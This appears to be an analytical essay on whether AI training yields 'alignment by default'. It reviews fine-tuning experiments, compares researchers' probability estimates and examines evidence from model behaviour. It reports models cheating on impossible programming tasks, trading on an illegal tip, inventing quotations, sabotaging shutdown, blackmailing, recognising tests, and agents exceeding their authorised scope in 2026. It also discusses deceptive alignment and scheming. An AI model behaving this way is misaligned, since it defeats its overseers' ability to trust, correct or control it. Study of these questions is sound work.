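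Another experiment trained models on between 1,000 and 10,000 examples of desirable behaviour, such as safe replies, and then on up to 2,000 examples of the opposite. Models with more of the desirable training started out better but deteriorated faster and ended up worse. The decline then levelled off, as the theory predicts for a model already close to its pretrained behaviour. Larger models and models with more pretraining deteriorated faster at first. The largest model in the size comparison had only 7 billion parameters, so the trend may not hold for current systems.

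In these examples, models lost good behaviour because the experimenters trained them on the opposite behaviour. The examples show how easily someone could undo alignment on purpose, but they are weaker evidence of what happens when a developer teaches a model to write better code. They also don't show that the good behaviour had depended on a value concept.

A model's tendency to return to its pretrained behaviour might even help alignment by default. If pretraining has already disposed the model to act well, this tendency would protect that disposition. Tice and colleagues cite the tendency as a reason to start alignment during pretraining. But if pretraining has given the model only the concept of human values, a return to pretrained behaviour could preserve the concept while removing the influence on behaviour that fine-tuning gave it.

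### Which stage has the most influence

A link between a model's motivation and a concept is most at risk from whichever training stages most affect the model's values. *Value Drifts* (2025) tracks models' positions on contested topics, such as immigration, during fine-tuning. The positions changed quickly and early, while the models were learning to imitate sample answers, and different sets of answers led to different positions. In one case, the probability of a neutral position changed by 0.38. Later preference training on a standard dataset had much less effect, changing the probabilities on immigration by at most 0.18.

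Brazilek and Tidmarsh saw a similar difference. Training their model to imitate ordinary sample answers greatly reduced its compassion, while reinforcement learning from an AI's feedback did not.

This counts against Wentworth's argument, because if imitation has already settled most of a model's expressed values, feedback may have little left to change. That would also help a good link survive, since later feedback would be less likely to break it. But a model's positions on immigration are opinions it states when asked, and its motivation could change even if those opinions stayed the same. The preference dataset may also have contained little that favoured one position over another, in which case we should expect only a small change.

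### Lost or only hidden

When a behaviour disappears, its dependence on a broad concept may remain. Soligo and colleagues found this when they used a weaker penalty on changes to the model's behaviour outside medicine. The model gave no misaligned replies to the general questions and appeared to have learned the narrow solution. But when they scaled up the weights it had learned, the general misalignment appeared. Training had attached the model's behaviour to the broad concept, but too weakly to affect its replies to those questions.

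Behaviour can also come back after it disappears. *An Emergent Mirage* describes models that seemed to recover from emergent misalignment after only a few good examples. Most of this apparent recovery was an effect of the length of the replies in the training data. Once the experimenters had evened out the lengths, they could repeatedly make the models misaligned and then aligned again. Golechha and colleagues saw some models learn to hack, lose almost all their reward and then learn to hack again more reliably.

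A good link could be hidden in the same way. The compassion that Brazilek and Tidmarsh's model lost might return after a little more training, or it might be gone permanently, and the model's score on 26 questions isn't enough to tell which. Scaling the weights from each stage of training, or measuring how many examples it takes to restore the behaviour, would better indicate whether the link had survived.

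## What the probability estimates have rested on

In 2020, several years before the fine-tuning experiments described above, Wentworth put the chance of alignment by default at about 10%. He estimated the probability of two steps separately, so we can check what supports each estimate. Most later estimates are single figures, and several are for a different event.

### Wentworth's two factors

In *Alignment By Default*, Wentworth gave about a 70% chance that a broad class of systems trained for prediction would end up with a simple embedding of human values. If they did, he gave a 10–20% chance that later training would align a system by using that embedding. Multiplying the two gives 7–14%, which fits his overall estimate of about 10% in the short term. For the long term, he suggested "maybe half that".

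Wentworth extrapolated his 70% estimate from the simple embeddings that people have found in networks for trees and other complicated things. His largest source of doubt was how to reason about values, which are properties of people rather than objects. Another large source was that natural abstraction might be the wrong way to think about the subject, though even then he thought there was a reasonable chance of a simple embedding.

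Nothing comparable supports Wentworth's 10–20%. The range expresses how plausible he found his argument about a window of label quality, and it rests on the hope that developers will find training objectives inside that window by trial and error. He cited no experiment in which training had connected a system's behaviour to a concept it already had, let alone to a concept of values.

Halving the figure for the long term adds a third factor of about 50%, which also isn't based on any measurement. Wentworth assumed that people would use the first aligned AI to design its successors. An AI that really pursued human values wouldn't pass on ever larger errors, as one that only looked aligned might. But it could still make ordinary mistakes, and nobody would know for sure which kind they had.

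The 10% is the chance that this one route works. The other 90% includes futures in which people align AI by deliberate methods, so it isn't an estimate of the chance of catastrophe.

Wentworth later raised the first factor from 70% to at least 85% in a comment on someone else's review of the natural abstraction idea. He wrote that the 70% had covered both the general idea and the claim that the inputs to human values (the things people care about) are natural abstractions.

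Putting 85% into the original calculation gives 8.5–17%. But if the 85% is only the chance that a model has concepts of the things people care about, the calculation also needs the chance that such a model has a simple representation of how people value them. If that chance is 50%, the result falls to about 4–8.5%. So his greater confidence in the first factor doesn't necessarily make alignment by default more likely than he first thought.

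For language models, we could put the first factor close to 100% if we count the ordinary, muddled concept of human values that they learn from text. But success would then be less valuable.

### Recalculating the product

The second factor matters far more than the first. Someone who expects training to attach motivation to the model's prediction of its raters almost every time might put it at 5%, while someone impressed by how readily fine-tuning attaches behaviour to broad concepts might put it at 60%. The table shows the product of the two factors for these values and for 20%, the top of Wentworth's range.

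| Second factor | First factor 70% | First factor 85% | 70%, factors rise together | 70%, one rises as the other falls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3.5% | 4.3% | 4.1% | 2.9% |
| 20% | 14% | 17% | 16.5% | 11.5% |
| 60% | 42% | 51% | 49.5% | 34.5% |

Raising the first factor from 70% to 85% multiplies the result by about 1.2, and even raising it to 100% would multiply the result by only 1.4. Raising the second factor from its lowest value to its highest multiplies the result by 12.

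The last two columns show what happens when the factors depend on each other. Suppose there are two equally likely cases. The first factor is 95% in one and 45% in the other, averaging 70%, and the second factor is one and a half times its average in one and half its average in the other. The true chance is higher than the product of the averages if both factors are high in the same case, and lower if one is high where the other is low.

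Wentworth's multiplication avoids this problem because he defined his second factor as the chance of success given that the first step works. The problem appears when someone raises the first factor and leaves the second unchanged. A more capable predictor probably has a clearer concept of human values, but it probably also has a clearer concept of its raters, which would lower the second factor. The last column may therefore be closer to the truth as models improve. In this example, though, dependence changes the result by less than a fifth, which is small compared with the disagreement about the second factor.

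The reviewer who doubted that ideal human values are a natural abstraction called 10% "much too high" but gave no figure of his own. He thought developers would still have to choose the right concepts, detect when those concepts break down in unfamiliar situations and test systems in isolation. He expected that if things went well, it would be because people had solved these problems by trial and error while AI developed slowly. The disagreement is partly about what counts as "default". Wentworth's estimate allows developers to try different objectives, and someone who counted more of their fixes as ordinary training would give a higher probability even if they expected the same future.

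### Estimates of other events

Other estimates sound similar but address quite different questions. *Simulators Increase the Likelihood of Alignment by Default* (2023) updates Wentworth's figure for language models. AI Impacts' *Conversation with Rohin Shah* (2019) records an AI safety researcher's estimate about extinction, and David Wheaton's *Deceptive Alignment is <1% Likely by Default* (2023) estimates the chance of one particular failure, deceptive alignment. The table lists them by date.

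| Estimate | Figure | Event | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shah, August 2019 | About 90% | Advanced AI does not cause human extinction by optimising against people | No additional intervention by "longtermists", people who give priority to the long-term future |
| Wentworth, 2020 | About 10% | Prediction followed by reward training yields an AI that pursues human values | AI continues on its 2020 course |
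| *Simulators Increase the Likelihood of Alignment by Default*, April 2023 | About 30% | The same route works | The first human-level AI is probably a language model |
| Wheaton, 2023 | Below 1% | A model with the wrong goal behaves well in training so that it can pursue that goal later | Developers use pretraining and human feedback |

The move from 10% to 30% rests on an argument about where a language model's thinking happens. Wentworth had imagined a separate reasoner that consults a model of the world and could adopt any concept in that model as a goal, including "tree". On the 2023 account, a language model is only the model of the world, and training gets it to simulate a particular character. Its training text contains many characters who act on human values and almost none who want to maximise the number of trees, so a character who acts on human values should be much easier to obtain.

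But a tree maximiser is a weak competitor. The same text contains many characters who flatter, conform and say what their listeners want to hear, and the argument includes no reason why reward training should pick a caring character over an ingratiating one. The post calls the relative frequency of these characters an open question. It suggests giving a pretrained model the start of a story about someone who might have one of several goals, then counting how often it writes each goal. It doesn't report a count, so the 30% is based on no more measurement than the 10–20%. With the first factor kept at 70%, the 30% estimate implies a second factor of about 43%.

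The post also considers whether the underlying model, rather than the character, might become an agent with its own goals. Its values would then come from being good at predicting text, and there would be no reason to expect them to resemble human values. A commenter added that no aligned superintelligence appears in the training data, so the model would have nothing to imitate when alignment matters most.

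Shah's 90% rests mostly on how he expected AI development to go and researchers to respond, rather than on what training does to a model's motives. His main reason was that AI would develop gradually, that systems would fail in small ways before they failed catastrophically, and that researchers would fix the causes rather than patch the symptoms. He pointed to the amount of research on fairness that followed the discovery that AI systems were unfair. He also expected more powerful systems to be easier to understand, because they would use more of the concepts people use. He called the figure extremely rough and gave it before adjusting for other researchers' opinions.

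Shah's last reason does not fit well with alignment by default. He thought AI systems would not have a goal that could be separated from their knowledge, because gradient descent gives them "a bunch of heuristics" that usually go along with high reward. This made him less confident in the standard arguments for danger, though he wasn't sure that it made AI safer. Such a system might never exterminate anyone, even if its choices had no link to its concept of human values. The event Shah estimated could therefore be very likely even if the one Wentworth estimated was very unlikely.

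Paraphrases have blurred this difference. *Rohin Shah on reasons for AI optimism* (Bergal, 2019) described the 90% as the chance that AI systems will be "safe without additional intervention", a much broader event. In the interview, Shah set aside outcomes such as people gradually losing control of an economy run by AI. He later told 80,000 Hours, in *Rohin Shah on DeepMind*, that nobody has very compelling arguments that AI will be dangerous by default or that it will be safe by default.

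Wheaton's argument concerns the order in which a model acquires the properties it needs to deceive its trainers in the way he describes. It needs goals that extend beyond the current training episode, or it gains nothing by waiting. It must also understand what its trainers want and know that it is in training. Wheaton argued that pretraining teaches a model what trainers want well before anything gives it long-term goals. Once it has that understanding, every training example on which its own goal and the trainers' goal would lead to different actions will push it towards the trainers' goal.

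This is close to the second step of Wentworth's argument and has the same weakness, because it depends on discordant cases having correct labels. If the raters make predictable mistakes, some of those cases push the model towards predicting its raters instead. Wheaton's estimate excluded models that directly seek reward, though in discussion he called them a much more plausible source of risk. A model that learned to care only about its raters' approval would therefore be consistent with his figure but would not be aligned.

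Researchers disagree directly about deceptive alignment. In a 2022 talk, *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, Evan Hubinger argued that it is the default outcome and the source of most of the existential risk from AI. Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope's essay *AI Is Easy to Control* (2023) estimated the chance of a wider event, an AI takeover, at about 1%. They argued that developers can inspect and adjust a neural network in ways that are impossible with a person. Their argument concerns what developers can do with their tools, so it also leaves open whether ordinary training would link an AI's motives to human values without those tools.

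### The case from observed behaviour

By 2025, people could argue from how models behaved. In *Alignment will happen by default. What's next?*, Adrià Garriga-Alonso (2025) described current models as "really nice and somewhat naive" and argued that more reward training had made them better at following their developers' intentions. He concluded that models learn what is good and bad in pretraining and that later training quickly pushes them towards the good. These are the two steps of Wentworth's argument, which Garriga-Alonso presented as a description of what had already happened. He said he was fairly but not fully convinced.

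One of Garriga-Alonso's main examples was an experiment in which a language model acted as a stock trader. Colleagues put it under pressure and mentioned an illegal tip, and it traded on the tip. He thought the model had inferred that its managers wanted this. The rate of such behaviour fell to nearly 0% when the instructions strongly discouraged it and rose to nearly 100% when they strongly encouraged it.

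This is good evidence that the model follows instructions, which is what he meant by alignment, but poor evidence that its motivation is linked to its concept of human values. If the model's choices depended on that concept, we would expect it to show some resistance when the instructions encouraged it to break the law.

He also cited an experiment that reduced lies from 25% to 5% by using a lie-detecting probe as part of the reward. He noted that models' written reasoning had never shown them planning to take over the world. He argued that if they were too weak to succeed, they were also too weak to hide such plans.

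One of several objections in the discussion under the post came from a commenter who had asked a chatbot for quotations from a scanned document. The chatbot couldn't read the document and invented quotations, then invented more when he insisted on real ones. He thought the model knew it couldn't read the file and was producing whatever would look good to him. Others thought this was an ordinary error, since an invented quotation will naturally resemble the one requested. The difference matters because we would expect a model that had learned to satisfy raters to produce whatever looks good.

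Another commenter cited Anthropic's documentation for Claude Opus 4.5, according to which the model cheated on impossible programming tasks 35% of the time even when the prompt asked it to say if a task was infeasible. An impossible task is a discordant case, because honesty and passing the tests require different actions.

Several people argued that the absence of plans to seize power in current models means little, because such plans would be useless to them now. They compared this to most employees, who never plot to take over the world. One of them added that the same inference would show that future models will never acquire any skill that current ones lack. Garriga-Alonso replied that models already know the argument for seeking power and reject it because they think it is wrong. He also reviewed published tests of whether models resist shutdown. One model sabotaged the shutdown almost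 every time, others did so in about 40% of cases, and some never did. He said that overall he didn't know what to make of this.

Commenters also gave probabilities, again for different events. One put alignment by default at about 40%, but defined "default" as hundreds of very capable people working on existing methods day and night. Another, who largely agreed with the post, still put the chance of an AI takeover above 5% even if a tenth of all AI investment went to safety. Wentworth had asked what would happen if researchers kept trying whatever seemed to work, but five years later "default" had come to include a large professional effort to find and remove bad behaviour.

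Good behaviour in ordinary conversations should change these estimates very little. Suppose we start with a 10% chance that a model's choices are linked to its concept of human values. A model with the link would certainly behave well in such conversations, and a model without it would do so with 95% probability, because raters reward good behaviour. Seeing the good behaviour then raises the chance of a link to only about 10.5%.

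Seeing good behaviour in a million conversations may not help much more than seeing it in one. If a wish for approval produces good behaviour in one conversation, it will probably do so in the others too, so they aren't separate pieces of evidence. To learn more, we need situations in which a model whose motivation is attached to its concept of human values would act differently from a model whose motivation isn't.

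### Two assessments from Anthropic

Two Anthropic researchers have accepted much of the evidence about current models without concluding that the problem is solved. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Hubinger (2025) called most current models pretty well aligned. He thought that choosing between the values Claude 3 Opus would hold after ideal reflection and those of an average person would be a close call.

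He worried that current models have tested only the easy version of the problem. People can still read what a model has done and judge whether it was right, and the misbehaving models that researchers have found mostly wrote their bad intentions down. Neither may be true of more capable systems. He also expected training to select different characters as models become more capable. A weak model is bad at imitating a superintelligent AI, so training favours characters from ordinary fiction, whose villains are easy to recognise. A stronger model could imitate a more realistic schemer.

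In early 2024, Hubinger gave separate probabilities of catastrophe for three causes. He put the risk that pretraining alone produces a misaligned agent at 5–10%, and the risk from reward training that accidentally selects a bad character at 10–15%. His largest estimate, 20–25%, was for training on long real-world tasks, such as running a company. Such tasks reward acquiring resources and influence, and a model that learned to want these things would have a reason to pretend to be aligned. By late 2025 he had lowered the pretraining estimate to 1–5%, because larger models had continued to behave as predictors rather than agents. He still considered training on long real-world tasks the most worrying cause and thought developers had hardly begun it.

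The chance of at least one of the three catastrophes depends on how much they overlap. Using the revised figure for the first, it would be 31–45% if no two could happen together, 29–39% if they were independent, and 20–25% if the two less likely ones happened only when the most likely one did. Subtracting any of these figures from 100% doesn't give the chance of alignment by default, since a misaligned AI might not cause a catastrophe.

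Jan Leike was more optimistic in *Alignment is not solved* (2026), though he gave no probability. He relied mainly on automated audits, in which one AI tries to provoke a model into misbehaving and another scores the result. By this measure, Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, was much better aligned than the models Anthropic had released in May, and Opus 4.5, released in November, was better still. Models can sometimes tell that they are being tested, but when Anthropic removed a dataset that had encouraged this in Opus 4.5, the model became both less aware of tests and less misaligned.

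Opus 4.5 also cheated on 35% of impossible tasks. A model's overall audit score can improve even if the model still cheats when it can't pass tests honestly.

Leike's account also shows that this progress did not happen by default. Anthropic reduced one family of harmful behaviours, including blackmail, to almost zero by creating examples, prompts and reward data aimed specifically at it. Leike was encouraged by how easy this was, but added in a footnote that it would also be easy to make an equally capable evil version of Claude. If a model's good conduct is that easy to reverse, it would fail the test of surviving further training, at least when the person doing the training wants to reverse it.

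Both researchers hope to use AI to solve the harder version of the problem. Leike argued that developers need only a model that is as good as they are at alignment research, and that they could still check its work. A commenter objected that copies of one model make the same mistakes, so they can't correct each other as independent scientists do. Hubinger thought researchers would have to keep working on the hard problems themselves, partly because an AI that does alignment research must itself be aligned.

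*The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) similarly concludes that more capable models are better aligned on several measures, but not by enough to match the higher stakes.

### The agent incidents of 2026

In 2026, developers' own agents acted outside their authorised scope. That September, a commenter on Garriga-Alonso's post wrote that it had not aged well. Whether that criticism is fair depends on why the agents acted as they did.

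An agent might exceed its scope to find out how its work will be scored. Its behaviour would then depend on its idea of the grading process, the main rival to its concept of human values, and it would be pursuing a score at other people's expense.

An agent might instead misunderstand what it is allowed to do. For example, a model told to break into computers as a test of its hacking ability may mistake a real company's computers for part of the test if the test is misconfigured. A well-motivated agent could make the same error, though it would have no obvious reason to hide what it was doing.

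Someone who believed before the incidents that there was a 60% chance that training links a model's choices to its concept of human values should lower that to 33% if the incidents were three times as likely without such a link as with it. With a first factor of 70%, the product would fall from 42% to 23%. Someone who started at 10% would fall to about 4%. But if the agents simply misunderstood their instructions, and well-motivated agents would have done so just as often, these estimates shouldn't change. The incidents could therefore be much stronger evidence than ordinary good behaviour, but only if we can establish what the agents believed.

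The incidents should change Wheaton's estimate little, because an agent can want to understand its scorer without having the long-term goals that deceptive alignment requires. They could mildly support Shah's, since he predicted that AI would fail in small ways first and that developers would respond. But he expected developers to fix the causes, so his estimate should fall if the same kind of failure keeps recurring after they try to fix it.
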